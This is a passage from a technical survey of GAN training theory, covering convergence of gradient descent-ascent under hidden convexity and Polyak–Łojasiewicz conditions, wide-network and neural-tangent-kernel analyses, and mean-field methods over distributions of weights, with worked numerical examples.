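Their WGAN example comes from the work of Lei and colleagues on one-layer generators. The noise z is standard normal, the generator outputs (αz)², and the data are squares of standard normal numbers. The discriminator gives x the score vx, with a penalty v²/2 in place of the Lipschitz constraint. Then

V = (1 − α²)v − v²/2

V is concave in α when v is positive, so the game is not convex-concave in the weights. But if we write the generator's output as f = α², V becomes (1 − f)v − v²/2, which is linear in f and strictly concave in v. The theorem applies to every starting point with α ≠ 0.

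The gradient flow is

dα/dt = 2αv,  dv/dt = 1 − α² − v

and at α = 1, v = 0 the Jacobian is

J = [0, 2; −2, −1]

Its eigenvalues satisfy λ² + λ + 4 = 0, so they are about −0.5 ± 1.94i. The trajectory spirals in, and its distance shrinks by a factor of e in about two units of time, or a little over half a turn. Without the penalty, the eigenvalues are ±2i. The game is then the WGAN that Nagarajan and Kolter showed to cycle, and H explains the quantity it conserves. For positive α,

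H = (α² − 1 − 2 log α)/4 + v²/2

which is half of that conserved quantity, apart from a constant. With the penalty, dH/dt = −v².

H can fall while the ordinary distance to (1, 0) grows. At α = 2 and v = 0.1, H falls at a rate of 0.01, but half the squared distance grows at a rate of 0.09. A proof that required the ordinary distance to shrink would fail here even though training converges.

If α starts at 0, it stays there, because dα/dt is zero. The discriminator's weight v goes to 1, and training stops with a generator that outputs only zeros. This is not an equilibrium, because V is ½ − α² when v = 1, so the generator can lower V by moving α in either direction. It is also easy to avoid, since even from α = 10⁻¹⁰ and v = 0, α gets close to 1 in about 13 units of time, then spirals in. If α starts below 0, it goes to −1 instead, which gives the same distribution.

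Flokas and colleagues also ran the example with finite steps and averages over random samples. Training with the penalty still converged, and training without it kept cycling when the steps were small and the samples were large.

### One weight for every possible image

They treat the 2014 GAN in the same way. As in function space, its concavity in D supplies the required curvature, which the WGAN lacks without a penalty.

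However, this GAN is very different from a pair of neural networks because each function value has its own weight. The data in the simulation have only four possible values, so there are four weights for the probabilities and four for the discriminator's outputs. Sigmoids keep the probabilities and outputs between 0 and 1, and a Lagrange multiplier makes the probabilities add up to 1. The players still choose each function value independently, but on a scale distorted by the sigmoid. For black-and-white images of 28 by 28 pixels, each player would need 2⁷⁸⁴ weights, about 10²³⁶. Neural networks can handle images because they share weights between inputs.

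When the generator's outputs share weights, they follow dF/dt = −K ∂L/∂F, where the matrix K has nonzero entries off the diagonal. If K were constant and invertible, as it nearly is in very wide networks, ½(F − p)ᵀK⁻¹(F − p) could replace the generator's part of H. In general K changes during training, which adds a term to the derivative of this expression that can be positive. With separate weights, the integrals in H account for this change, because the speed of each output depends only on that output's value.

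*Solving Hidden Monotone Variational Inequalities with Surrogate Losses* (2024) presents a different algorithm that can avoid the problem. It computes the outputs that a step in output space would produce, then trains the weights to bring the network's outputs to those targets. This training is ordinary minimisation. It resembles Huang and Zhang's account of the 2014 algorithm, in which the generator takes only one gradient step towards its targets. The theory requires bounds on the singular values of the matrix of derivatives of the outputs with respect to the weights. The paper gives two extreme cases in which these bounds hold: linear models, and networks large enough to fit any data set.

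### The Polyak–Łojasiewicz condition

To prove convergence for shared weights and ordinary gradient steps, researchers have replaced convexity with a weaker condition. A function h(w) satisfies the Polyak–Łojasiewicz (PL) condition if, for some μ > 0 and every w,

½‖∇h(w)‖² ≥ μ(h(w) − min h)

The gradient can therefore vanish only at a global minimum. Along the gradient flow,

d(h − min h)/dt = −‖∇h‖² ≤ −2μ(h − min h)

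so h approaches its minimum exponentially. The function z² + 3 sin²z satisfies the condition, although it is not convex: its second derivative is −4 at z = π/2.

The PL condition follows from hidden strong convexity. Let the cost be C(F(θ)), where C curves upwards at least as much as a parabola with second derivative μ. Let J be the matrix of derivatives of the outputs with respect to θ, and σ the smallest singular value of Jᵀ counted over all outputs, which is zero if some change in the outputs is impossible. Then

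½‖Jᵀ∇C‖² ≥ ½σ²‖∇C‖² ≥ μσ²(C − min C)

so the condition holds with constant μσ². The number σ² is the smallest eigenvalue of the tangent kernel matrix for the training inputs. For the network f(x) = wx with inputs 1 and 2, the eigenvalues are 5 and 0. The bound is then useless, and in the earlier example training indeed stopped short of the targets.

A game satisfies the two-sided PL condition if V satisfies it in θ for every fixed φ, and −V satisfies it in φ for every fixed θ. Yang, Kiyavash and He (2020), in *Global Convergence and Variance-Reduced Optimization for a Class of Nonconvex-Nonconcave Minimax Problems*, introduced this version. They showed that every point where both gradients vanish is then an equilibrium, and that alternating GDA converges to an equilibrium from any start if one exists and the step sizes are right. Their proof tracks

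P = [M(θ) − min M] + (1/10)[M(θ) − V(θ, φ)]

where M(θ) is the maximum of V over φ. The first part is the generator's distance from its best value against an optimal opponent, and the second is how far the current opponent falls short of that optimum.

Suppose both PL constants equal μ, let ℓ bound how fast the gradients change, and let κ = ℓ/μ. The theorem sets the maximiser's step size to 1/ℓ and the minimiser's to 1/(18κ²ℓ). Each step then multiplies P by at most 1 − 1/(36κ³). For κ = 10, the maximiser's step size is 1,800 times the minimiser's, and the bound guarantees that P shrinks by a factor of e within about 36,000 steps. For κ = 100, the guarantee takes about 36 million steps.

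### Wide networks that share weights

Patel and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis (2025), in *Solving Neural Min-Max Games*, used this theorem to prove convergence for networks with one hidden layer. Their value function has the form

L = I₁(F) + I₂(F, G) − I₃(G)

Here F and G are the two networks' outputs at fixed training inputs. The main assumptions of their Theorem 3.8 are these:

1. I₁ and I₃ are sums of smooth, strongly convex losses, one for each network output.
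2. The coupling term I₂ is bilinear in F and G, with known, fixed coefficients.
3. The activations are smooth, and the training inputs have length 1 and point in sufficiently varied directions.
4. The initial weights are random normal numbers, and they are small enough.
5. Each hidden layer has at least about μ²n³/d units, up to constant and logarithmic factors, where n is the number of training inputs, d is their dimension and μ is the strength of the convexity.

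With high probability over the initial weights, alternating GDA then converges exponentially to an equilibrium. The number of steps needed to reach an accuracy of ε grows like (ℓ/μ)³ log(1/ε), multiplied by a factor that depends on the widths, n and d.

The main difficulty in the proof is that the PL constants depend on σ, which changes during training. If σ falls to zero, so do the constants, and the guarantee no longer holds. A wide random network probably starts with σ well above zero. Because the network is smooth, σ stays at least half its initial value while the weights remain within some radius R of where they began. Patel and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis therefore need to show that the weights stay within that radius throughout training.

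They do this by bounding the length of the path. While the weights stay within the radius R, the two-sided PL condition holds, so P shrinks by a constant factor at every step and the steps get shorter with it. If the first step were at most 0.01 long, for example, and the bound on the length fell by 1% each time, the path could be at most 1 long. In general, its length is at most a constant times the square root of the initial P, which is less than R if there are enough hidden units. Since the condition can't fail until the weights have moved a distance of R, they never leave the region.

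A small initial P also means that training begins fairly close to an equilibrium, as Patel and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis point out. The theorem shows that a random start in a wide enough network is probably near a solution, in a region where the PL condition holds, but not that wide networks converge from every starting point.

For the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10, with 3,072 numbers each, the required width n³/d is about 4 × 10¹⁰ hidden units, leaving aside constants, logarithms and μ². The first layer alone would have about n³, or 10¹⁴, weights. Sun and colleagues' theorem needed far narrower networks, but it showed only that descending paths exist, not that training follows them. Patel and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis cite results for ordinary minimisation in which the required width grows like n^(3/2) or more slowly. They attribute their cubic requirement to the more general losses they allow,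 which make the trajectory harder to control.

They did not test this theorem in experiments, but they did test a related one about fixed random networks, where each player chooses the input to its network instead of the weights.

### Equal speeds can circle forever

The two-sided PL condition does not guarantee convergence if both players learn at the same speed. Mourrat (2026), in *PL Conditions Do Not Guarantee Convergence of Gradient Descent-Ascent Dynamics*, constructed a smooth function V(x, y) on a square that satisfies the condition in both variables. Its only critical point, the origin, is an equilibrium, but gradient flow from a whole region of starting points circles the origin forever.

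Close to the origin, the function is

V = γx²/2 + xy − γy²/2, with γ ≈ 0.253

and the eigenvalues are −0.253 ± i, so nearby trajectories spiral in quickly. Further out, Mourrat gradually bends the level lines of V until the flow conserves

3x⁴ + 4x³y + 6x²y² − 4xy³ + 3y⁴

The level curves of this quantity are closed and look like tilted squares with rounded corners. A trajectory that starts on one of the outer curves stays on it. Unlike the limit cycles that Hsieh and colleagues found, these orbits do not attract nearby trajectories.

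Such a game can exist because the PL condition only concerns how well each player would do against a fixed opponent. Mourrat shows that a non-constant function of one variable on a bounded interval satisfies it exactly when the function curves upwards wherever its slope is zero, which leaves the function largely unconstrained elsewhere. The distance argument for convex-concave games also requires that the two players' combined movement not lead away from the equilibrium, which the PL condition does not guarantee.

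Even strong convexity in one variable does not guarantee convergence. Mourrat replaces V by e^(βV)/β, which multiplies both players' gradients by the same positive factor, e^(βV), so the trajectories keep their shape and only their speed changes. For large enough β, the new function is strongly convex in x and still satisfies the PL condition in y, yet the flow still circles.

Mourrat's result is compatible with the theorem about wide networks. Yang and colleagues' proof makes the minimiser's steps much smaller than the maximiser's, while Mourrat's players move at equal speeds. The starting points also differ, since very wide networks with random weights start fairly close to an equilibrium. Mourrat proves that under the two-sided condition the equal-speed flow converges if it starts close enough to an equilibrium, except in degenerate cases.

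The ratio of the step sizes seems to matter more than alternation, which Patel and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis call crucial. In *Faster Stochastic Algorithms for Minimax Optimization under Polyak–Łojasiewicz Conditions*, Chen, Yao and Luo (2023) obtained the same convergence rate for simultaneous GDA with unequal step sizes. Yang and colleagues found that alternating GDA with equal step sizes, even small ones, may fail to reach an equilibrium. Mourrat's theorem covers continuous time, and he expects but has not proved that the same failure occurs with finite steps.

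### How much faster the maximiser must learn

In *Continuous-Time Analysis for Minimax and Bilevel Problems*, Lee, Kwon and Kwon (2026) give an explicit ratio of learning speeds for gradient flow. They assume that V is strongly concave in φ with constant μ, and that its gradient with respect to θ changes with φ at a rate of at most L_θφ. If φ learns at least 1.25(L_θφ/μ)² times as fast as θ, the average squared gradient of M over a training time T shrinks like 1/T. For L_θφ/μ = 10, this ratio is 125.

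A better proof could not remove the square from this ratio when the PL condition replaces strong concavity. Ha (2026), in *Stochastic Gradient Descent Ascent is Suboptimal for Nonconvex-PŁ Min-Max Games*, proved that if V satisfies the condition only in φ, any ratio that grows more slowly than κ² can fail to bring the gradient of M to zero, even without minibatch noise. Li, Farnia and colleagues had shown that a ratio just above κ is enough near a Stackelberg equilibrium. A run that starts far from a solution can therefore need a much larger ratio than one that starts nearby.

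With exact gradients, the number of steps in Ha's worst cases also grows in proportion to the ratio. With noisy gradients, the number needed to bring the gradient of M below ε contains a term proportional to κ⁴/ε⁴, whatever fixed ratio is chosen. Ha's examples allow the minimiser's problem to be non-convex without any PL condition, so they do not show how much separation is needed when the two-sided condition holds.

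### Does a GAN satisfy the assumptions?

Patel and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis list the GAN as their first example of a hidden convex-concave game. They rewrite the average over generated samples as an average over real ones:

V = E_data[log D(x) + (p_g(x)/p_data(x)) log(1 − D(x))]

This is valid if the generator puts probability only where there are data. It is linear in p_g and concave in D, but it does not satisfy the assumptions of their convergence theorem.

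The theorem requires a strongly convex loss for the minimiser, but V is only linear in p_g. Adding the penalty (λ/2)Σp_g(x)² would make the loss strongly convex but would also move the solution away from the data distribution. Suppose the data have two possible values with probabilities 0.8 and 0.2. With λ = 0.1, the generator's best choice against an optimal discriminator is about 0.78 and 0.22. A penalty centred on the true probabilities would avoid this error, but using it would require already knowing the data distribution.

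The coupling is not bilinear either, because p_g multiplies log(1 − D) rather than D. This is easier to fix. If the discriminator's network outputs h = log(1 − D), the coupling term becomes p_g·h, and the remaining term, log(1 − e^h), is concave in h. Its second derivative is −2 at D = ½, but it goes to zero as D approaches 1 and to minus infinity as D approaches 0. The assumptions of strong concavity and smoothness therefore hold only if D stays away from 0 and 1. Another problem is that the coefficients contain 1/p_data(x), which is unknown for real images.

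Most importantly, the theorem would need a network that outputs the density p_g(x) when given x. A GAN's generator outputs samples, and its density is usually impossible to compute. Flokas and colleagues' theorem allows V to be linear in p_g, so it does not need the extra penalty, but it also assumes that the generator outputs the probabilities.

We could instead take the samples G(z) as the generator's outputs. V then contains the term log(1 − D(G(z))), so the discriminator's inputs change whenever the generator learns. In both theorems, L combines two lists of outputs that the players compute separately, but here no fixed list of discriminator outputs is enough. V is also no longer convex in the generator's outputs, which brings back the bad minima that Sun and colleagues counted.

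## Very wide networks: when weights behave almost like functions

The theorem of Patel and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis needs wide networks because their weights stay close to where they started. If a network is wide enough, its tangent kernel hardly changes during training either. The network uwx from the first section shows why. Put N copies side by side, each with its own weights:

f(x) = (1/√N) Σ u_i w_i x

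The kernel at x = 1 is K = (1/N) Σ (u_i² + w_i²). If the weights start as standard normal random numbers, K starts near 2 for large N. Along the gradient flow, K² − 4f(1)²/N stays constant. Suppose K starts at exactly 2 and training raises f(1) from 0 to 1. K then grows to 2.83 with N = 1, but only to 2.01 with N = 100, because the change in f is spread across the copies and each weight barely moves.

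Jacot and colleagues showed that K stays constant during training in the limit of infinite width. The network is then linear in its weights, and its outputs follow the function-space flow passed through a fixed linear map. This restores concavity for the discriminator, since V is concave in the scores and the scores are now linear in φ. The generator's side of the game does not become convex. *WGAN with an Infinitely Wide Generator Has No Spurious Stationary Points* (No, Yoon and colleagues, 2021) points out that V depends on the samples through the discriminator, which remains a nonlinear function of its input however wide the networks are.

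### A discriminator with a slope everywhere

Franceschi, de Bézenac and colleagues (2022), in *A Neural Tangent Kernel Perspective of GANs*, used the fixed kernel to repair a defect in earlier analyses. Those analyses, like the 2014 theory, let the discriminator be any function, so V does not determine its values where there are no samples. Because training uses finitely many samples, either no optimal discriminator exists or infinitely many do, and these need to agree only at the samples. The slope that moves a generated sample is therefore undefined.

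A neural network doesn't have this freedom. With a fixed kernel, training a discriminator f for a time t gives

f_t(x) = f_0(x) + E[K(x, x′) h_t(x′)]

where the average is over the training samples x′, and h_t(x′) is the functional gradient at x′ added up over the training time. This formula gives f_t a value at every x. For losses with suitably smooth derivatives, Franceschi and colleagues proved that f_t is unique. It is smooth everywhere if the activations are smooth, and almost everywhere for ReLU networks with bias terms.

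Suppose there is one real sample at 0 and one generated sample at 1, and the kernel is Gaussian, K(x, x′) = e^(−(x − x′)²/2). In the least-squares GAN, the discriminator learns to score real samples 1 and generated ones −1. Trained to completion from f_0 = 0, it becomes

f(x) = 2.54 (e^(−x²/2) − e^(−(x−1)²/2))

Its slope at the generated sample is −1.54, so the score rises towards the real sample. Under the older theory, there would be no gradient here, because the discriminator can reach its two target scores wherever the generated sample lies, so its loss is the same for every position. The generator gets a gradient because it uses a separate objective, the square of the score, and differentiates it with the discriminator held fixed. If it instead maximized the discriminator's loss, the gradient would vanish, because a score of −1 already minimizes that loss.

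### What flow the generated samples follow

The generator has a tangent kernel too. If that kernel is zero between different noise vectors, the samples move independently, and Franceschi and colleagues describe their motion as a Wasserstein gradient flow, in which each sample moves down the gradient of some loss defined on distributions. If the kernel couples the samples, each one also follows the gradients at the others, which gives a Stein gradient flow. The loss decreases along both flows, provided a loss matching the discriminator's signal exists.

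They identified this loss for the WGAN's value function without a Lipschitz constraint, assuming that the discriminator restarts from zero before every generator step. After a time t, the score is

f_t(x) = t (E_data[K(x, y)] − E_g[K(x, y)])

with y the sample averaged over, and the generator's loss is proportional to the squared maximum mean discrepancy (MMD):

MMD² = E[K(y, y′)] + E[K(x, x′)] − 2E[K(x, y)]

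Here y and y′ are independent real samples, and x and x′ are independent generated samples. For many kernels, the MMD is zero only when the two distributions are equal. The discriminator's limited training time keeps its slope finite, so Franceschi and colleagues conclude that useful gradients do not require the Lipschitz constraint.

A decreasing loss can still stop short of its minimum. Suppose the data are two points, at 0 and 10, the kernel is still Gaussian, and two generated samples start very close to 0. The samples push each other apart and come to rest near −0.68 and 0.68. The squared MMD falls from 0.5 to 0.40 and stays there, because the pull from the data point at 10 is below 10⁻¹⁸.

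The kernels of ReLU networks reach further. *RAMPAGE* (2026) gives one for a Dirac-GAN on a circle, with the data at angle 0 and the generated sample at angle θ:

k(θ) = (sin|θ| + (π − |θ|) cos θ)/π

The squared MMD is 2(1 − k(θ)), which increases from θ = 0 to θ = π. It is not convex, but gradient descent would still move a single sample to the data from any starting point except the opposite one.

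Franceschi and colleagues tested several discriminators on eight Gaussians. With the WGAN's value function, an infinitely wide ReLU discriminator with bias terms matched the target perfectly. Networks of finite width did considerably worse, and so did the Gaussian kernel, perhaps partly because of its short range. Removing the bias terms worsened the results in every case. In a separate comparison with the samples held fixed, discriminators of ordinary width had score landscapes close to the infinite-width ones. These experiments moved the samples directly and reset the discriminator at every step, so they did not test a generator network or a discriminator that keeps its weights from one step to the next.

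### A wide generator without spurious stationary points

No and colleagues do cover a generator network. Both players have one hidden layer of random features that stays fixed, and they learn only their output weights. The discriminator's score is Σ η_j ψ_j(x), where the ψ_j are sigmoid-like functions of random combinations of the coordinates of x. A penalty ½‖η‖² replaces the WGAN's Lipschitz constraint. Against the best η, the generator's loss is

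J(θ) = ½‖r‖²,  with r_j = E_data[ψ_j(x)] − E_g[ψ_j(x)]

A stationary point is spurious if it is not a global minimum. Theorem 4 states that if the generator is infinitely wide and the discriminator has no more features than a sample has coordinates, then with probability 1 every stationary point has J = 0.

An infinitely wide generator can approximate any change in its outputs, including one that changes the output at a chosen noise vector z and leaves almost all others the same. At a stationary point, no such change lowers J to first order, so Σ r_j ∇ψ_j(G(z)) = 0 for every z. Each slope ∇ψ_j points along its own random direction. Up to n random directions in n dimensions are linearly independent, so the sum can be zero only if every r_j is zero.

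With more than n features, the slopes can cancel at a single point. Theorem 6 therefore also requires the generator's outputs to fill some small ball. For the slopes to cancel throughout the ball, Σ r_j ψ_j would have to be constant there, which is impossible for random sigmoid or tanh features unless every r_j is zero. So a spurious stationary point can occur only if the generator's outputs are degenerate, for instance if they lie on a surface.

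The finite-width version, Theorem 8, again allows the discriminator at most n features. For any bound C and any failure probability, a wide enough finite generator ensures, except with that probability, that every stationary point whose weights' absolute values sum to at most C is a global minimum. No and colleagues give no explicit width, and say that the one their proof would yield is complicated and loose.

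J = 0 also does not guarantee that the generator matches the data. In one dimension, Theorem 4 allows a single feature, tanh(ax + b). If half of the data lie at −1 and half at +1, a generator that always outputs one suitable number gives this feature the right average. J is then zero, although the JSD is at its maximum. Because the theorem allows such a limited discriminator, it does not contradict Sun and colleagues' count of bad minima, which assumed a discriminator that can take any values.

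Training can cycle even when there are no spurious stationary points, as the game V = xy shows. No and colleagues avoid this by using a step size of exactly 1 for the discriminator. Each step then replaces the discriminator's old weights with an unbiased estimate of the best response, so the whole procedure is stochastic gradient descent on J.

They also plotted J for a mixture of two Gaussians. With two generator features, the surface had several suboptimal local minima. With ten features, a random two-dimensional slice of the surface showed none, though they could exist outside that slice. A generator with 5,000 features learned a mixture of eight Gaussians. In their experiments, some gradients almost vanished, which the infinite-width theorem does not address.

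### Simultaneous steps with a wide generator

Balaji, Sajedi and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding Overparameterization in Generative Adversarial Networks*, proved global convergence for simultaneous GDA. Their generator is B·ReLU(Wz), with d noise inputs, k hidden units and m outputs. In the generator, training changes only the hidden layer's weights W and leaves the random output matrix B fixed. The discriminator is also trained, but it is linear, with score δ·x and a penalty ½‖δ‖², so it can compare only the means of the real and generated samples.

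If k is at least a constant times m d⁴ (log d)³, then with high probability the error in the mean after T steps is at most

5 (1 − 10⁻⁵ ημ)^T

times the initial error. Here μ is the discriminator's step size and η a rescaled step size for the generator, both at most 1. With both at 1, the bound shrinks by a factor of e every 100,000 steps. For 100 noise inputs and the 3,072 outputs of a CIFAR-10 image, m d⁴ is about 3 × 10¹¹ hidden units.

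The proof approximates the wide generator by one that is linear in its weights. Take a direction in which the generator's kernel has eigenvalue κ. With h the generator's actual step size, the error r in the mean and the discriminator's weight δ obey

r_new = r − hκδ,  δ_new = (1 − μ)δ + μr

This pair converges whenever hκ is below 1. Without the penalty, the second equation becomes δ_new = δ + μr, and the pair spirals outwards at every step size, as simultaneous steps do for V = xy. The penalty stops the rotation, and the large width keeps κ positive and nearly constant. Balaji and colleagues also have a more general theorem that could cover deep generators and discriminators with random features, but they have not worked out the width it requires.

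They then trained two kinds of image GAN, DCGAN and a residual network, on CIFAR-10 and CelebA. The generator and discriminator had the same number of filters per layer, k, which ranged from 8 to 256 for DCGAN and from 16 to 256 for the residual network. Wider networks had lower FID and converged faster and more steadily. The improvement levelled off beyond k = 64 for DCGAN and k = 128 for the residual network, which were already the standard sizes. For fully connected networks on handwritten digits, FID rose slightly between widths of 1,024 and 2,048. Width thus helped these GANs at sizes far below those in the theorem, and with non-linear discriminators that the theorem does not cover.

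Width can also destabilise training if the learning rate stays the same. Hyun, Lee and Heo (2025), in *Scalable GANs with Transformers*, found that enlarging their GANs without changing other settings often made training diverge. In a wider network, more weights contribute to each output, so the same learning rate moves the outputs further. They made the learning rate inversely proportional to the number of channels. With this change, training was stable at all four model sizes and larger models had lower FID. The largest reached 2.18 on ImageNet after 60 passes over the data, though slope penalties and several other measures also contributed. Balaji and colleagues' theorem also requires a smaller generator step size as width grows, shrinking like 1/k.

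### How the kernel's width affects the rate

A kernel discriminator also allows exact local convergence rates. In *Local Convergence of Gradient Descent-Ascent for Training Generative Adversarial Networks*, Becker, Pandit and colleagues (2023) let generated samples move directly and assumed that the real points lie too far apart to influence one another. The discriminator f maximises the WGAN's value minus (λ/2)‖f‖², where ‖f‖ is the kernel's norm. A Gaussian kernel e^(−(x − x′)²/2σ²) has width σ, which is unrelated to the number of units in a network.

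Consider a real point with probability p and one generated sample near it with probability q. With equal learning rates and small steps, deviations from the equilibrium decay at rates given by the real parts of

λ and m ± √(m² − pq/σ²),  where m = ½[λ + q(p − q)/(λσ²)]

If p = q, the second pair is λ/2 ± √(λ²/4 − q²/σ²). This is the same damped spring as in the Dirac-GAN, with λ as the friction. The damping disappears as λ goes to zero, so making the discriminator infinitely wide does not by itself prevent circling.

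For λ = 1, p = 1 and q = 0.8, the formula gives these values:

| Kernel width σ | Slowest rate of decay | Speed of rotation |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.05 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.25 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.58 | 0.68 |
| 0.4 | 1 | 2 |
| 0.2 | 1 | 3.7 |

Narrowing the kernel speeds up convergence until σ reaches √(q(p − q))/λ, which is 0.4 here. Below that, the penalty determines the rate, and narrowing the kernel further adds rotation without speeding up convergence. A narrower kernel also requires smaller steps and attracts only nearby samples. The largest stable step size is about 1.45 for σ = 1 and 0.25 for σ = 0.2. At a distance of 1, the slope of the Gaussian kernel is 0.61 for σ = 1 but less than 0.0001 for σ = 0.2.

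When several generated samples, each with probability q, sit on the same real point, an additional rate describes how quickly a small spread among them shrinks. This rate is q/(λσ²) times the real point's probability minus the samples' total probability. If the samples' total is larger, the rate is negative and they drift apart, as the two samples near 0 did in the MMD example. If the two probabilities are equal, the rate is zero and the spread does not shrink exponentially.

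### Cycling with a fixed generator kernel

Franceschi and colleagues' experiments used a generator kernel that lets samples move independently. In *Effective Dynamics of Generative Adversarial Networks*, Durr, Mroueh and colleagues (2022) studied a kernel that couples the samples' movements. High-dimensional random noise vectors are almost perpendicular to one another, so the kernel of a very wide generator is roughly g₁ for a noise vector with itself and g₂ for two different ones. Durr and colleagues used such a kernel to move 2,000 samples, with a ring of eight Gaussians as the target and an ordinary discriminator network trained by gradient steps.

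The samples spread out and covered all eight Gaussians when g₂ = 0, but when g₂ = g₁/5 they stayed together and moved from one Gaussian to the next indefinitely. This may be because, in the second case, the kernel matrix has eigenvalue g₁ + 1999g₂ = 400.8g₁ for movements that all samples share, but only g₁ − g₂ = 0.8g₁ for movements that separate them. The samples therefore respond about 500 times as strongly to a pull they all share as to pulls that would separate them.

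How long the discriminator trains also matters. Cao, So and colleagues (2026), in *When and Why Adversarial Training Improves PINNs*, extended the kernel analysis to networks that learn to solve differential equations, with a discriminator that compares the remaining errors with zero. They showed that even with a fixed kernel, the total squared error can rise if the discriminator weights the errors badly. For Laplace's equation, they varied the schedule from 1,000 generator steps per discriminator step to 1,000 discriminator steps per generator step. The final error was lowest between these extremes, so training the discriminator closer to its optimum eventually made the result worse.

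### Discriminators whose kernel changes

More fundamentally, the review *Deep Learning Theory through the Lens of Statistical Physics* (2026) explains that a fixed kernel cannot describe feature learning, in which a network reorganises its internal representation of the data during training. No and colleagues fix the hidden features, and in Balaji and colleagues' proof the features barely change.

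*Solvable High-Dimensional GAN Dynamics under Structured and Mismatched Second Moments* analyses a discriminator that does learn features. Its score is ‖Wᵀx‖², where the columns of W are the directions it has learned, so its tangent kernel, 4(x·x′)(Wᵀx·Wᵀx′), changes as W does. The data consist of a signal along a few unknown directions plus noise in all n dimensions, and a linear generator must learn those directions. Each training step uses one real and one generated sample. As n grows, the overlaps between the true, generated and discriminator directions follow a deterministic differential equation, with an average error of order 1/√n.

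Let r_D and r_G be the two players' learning rates, and let the noise have variance 1. If the generator's signal has the same strengths as the real one, learning starts once some direction has a strength above r_D. Weaker signals are hidden by the noise of the single-sample steps. Perfect recovery is locally stable only if every strength is below 2r_D²/r_G. With r_D = 0.1 and r_G = 0.01, all strengths must therefore lie between 0.1 and 2.

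*Exploring the Precise Dynamics of Single-Layer GAN Models* (2024) reports that in an earlier single-feature model of this type, the learning rates relative to the noise also determine whether training leads to convergence, oscillation or mode collapse. The 2026 stability conditions are only local. The quadratic discriminator also responds only to second moments, so it cannot distinguish a mixture of several classes from a single Gaussian with the same second moments.

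## Training distributions over weights: convexity regained, convergence not

Width alone does not make the generator's side of the game convex. The whole game becomes convex-concave, at any width, if each player holds a probability distribution over weights instead of a single setting. Let μ be the generator's distribution over θ and ν the discriminator's distribution over φ. The players then compete over the expected value

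L(μ, ν) = ∬ V(θ, φ) dμ(θ) dν(φ)

L is linear in each of μ and ν when the other is fixed, however irregular V is. The generator produces a sample by drawing θ from μ and running the network with those weights. Mixing two distributions over weights therefore also mixes the sample densities, as in the 2014 proof.

A game can also have an equilibrium in distributions over weights when it has none in single weights. Suppose V = (x − y)², where x and y lie between 0 and 1, x is chosen to minimize V, and y is chosen to maximize it. No pair of single values is an equilibrium, but if x is ½ and y is 0 or 1 with equal probability, neither player can gain by changing strategy. Glicksberg proved in 1952 that an equilibrium in distributions exists whenever V is continuous and the weights lie in a closed and bounded set.

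### Reweighting

*Finding Mixed Nash Equilibria of Generative Adversarial Networks* (Hsieh, Liu and Cevher, 2018) uses mirror descent to look for a mixed Nash equilibrium of the WGAN. Let U(θ) be the expected value of V for a generator with weights θ against the discriminator's current distribution. Each step multiplies the density μ(θ) by e^(−ηU(θ)), where η is the step size, and rescales it so that the total probability is 1. The discriminator's update is the same with the opposite sign. These updates shift probability toward better weights by changing the density at each point directly, so probability does not have to move through the weights in between.

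If both players average their distributions over T steps, the value of the game provably comes within order 1/√T of its equilibrium value. Mirror-prox, which takes a trial step first as extragradient does, improves this to 1/T, but only with exact gradients. Both bounds contain the divergence KL(μ⋆‖μ₁) between the equilibrium and the starting distribution. If the equilibrium is concentrated on isolated points, as in the game (x − y)², and the starting distribution is a density, this divergence is infinite and the bounds give no guarantee.

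An entropy term solves this problem and also makes averaging unnecessary. Let H(μ) = ∫ μ log μ, which is low when μ is spread out, and let

F(μ, ν) = L(μ, ν) + εH(μ) − εH(ν)

with ε > 0. H is strictly convex, so F has at most one equilibrium (μ⋆, ν⋆). In the game (x − y)², the density of x at the equilibrium is proportional to e^(−(x−½)²/ε), and that of y to e^((y−½)²/ε). For ε = 0.01, x has a standard deviation of about 0.07 around ½, and y is typically about 0.01 from one of the ends.

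Now let both players reweight continuously to improve F instead of L. The generator's log density then changes at the rate −U(θ) − ε log μ(θ), plus a constant that keeps the total probability at 1. Differentiating the two divergences gives

d/dt KL(μ⋆‖μ) = F(μ⋆, ν) − F(μ, ν) − ε KL(μ⋆‖μ)

d/dt KL(ν⋆‖ν) = F(μ, ν) − F(μ, ν⋆) − ε KL(ν⋆‖ν)

In the sum, F(μ, ν) cancels, and F(μ⋆, ν) − F(μ, ν⋆) is zero or negative by the definition of equilibrium. This is the distance argument for convex-concave games, with KL divergence as the distance. If the total divergence is finite at the start, it shrinks at least as fast as e^(−εt) for every V. Without entropy, the last terms vanish and the distributions may circle.

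No computer can store a density over millions of weights, so Hsieh and colleagues made two approximations. First, they sampled each distribution with Langevin dynamics, which adds random noise to gradient steps. Each new distribution depends on all the earlier samples, so the total computation grows like T². Second, to avoid this growth, they replaced each distribution with a running mean of its samples, which leaves one generator and one discriminator. Their convergence rates do not cover this final algorithm. In a test on photographs of bedrooms, images from the GAN trained with Adam had degenerated into noise after 100,000 iterations. Hsieh and colleagues judged the new method's images better than those from RMSProp, another common optimiser, but reported no numerical scores.

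### Many copies of each network

Domingo-Enrich, Jelassi and colleagues (2020), in *A mean-field analysis of two-player zero-sum games*, represented each distribution by N copies of the network, which all train together:

dθ_i = −(1/N) Σ_j ∂V/∂θ(θ_i, φ_j) dt + √(2ε) dB_i

dφ_j = (1/N) Σ_i ∂V/∂φ(θ_i, φ_j) dt + √(2ε) dB′_j

Each generator descends its average value against all the discriminators, and each discriminator ascends its average value against all the generators. The terms dB_i and dB′_j are independent random noise. Without the noise, copies that start with the same weights stay identical, and training reduces to ordinary GDA.

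The noise has the same effect as the entropy term. As N grows, the two distributions of copies follow a gradient descent-ascent flow on F, called mean-field Langevin descent-ascent. Unlike reweighting, this flow changes a distribution only by moving its probability gradually through the space of weights.

Domingo-Enrich and colleagues assumed that V is smooth and that the weights lie on a closed, bounded surface without edges, such as a torus. They proved that F then has exactly one equilibrium and that the flow converges to it if it converges at all, but they did not prove that the flow converges. When ε is small, this equilibrium is close to an equilibrium of the original game, but their bound requires ε to shrink at least in inverse proportion to the number of weights. For a million weights and an accuracy of 0.1, ε must be roughly 10⁻⁸ or less.

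They also studied a method that moves and reweights the copies at the same time. Its guarantee applies to time averages and requires movement to be slow compared with reweighting, so movement enters the proof only as a disturbance. Movement mattered more in experiments on random polynomial games. Reweighting alone worked well in low dimensions but badly in high ones, where a fixed set of copies is unlikely to include good weights. The methods that moved the copies still worked in high dimensions.

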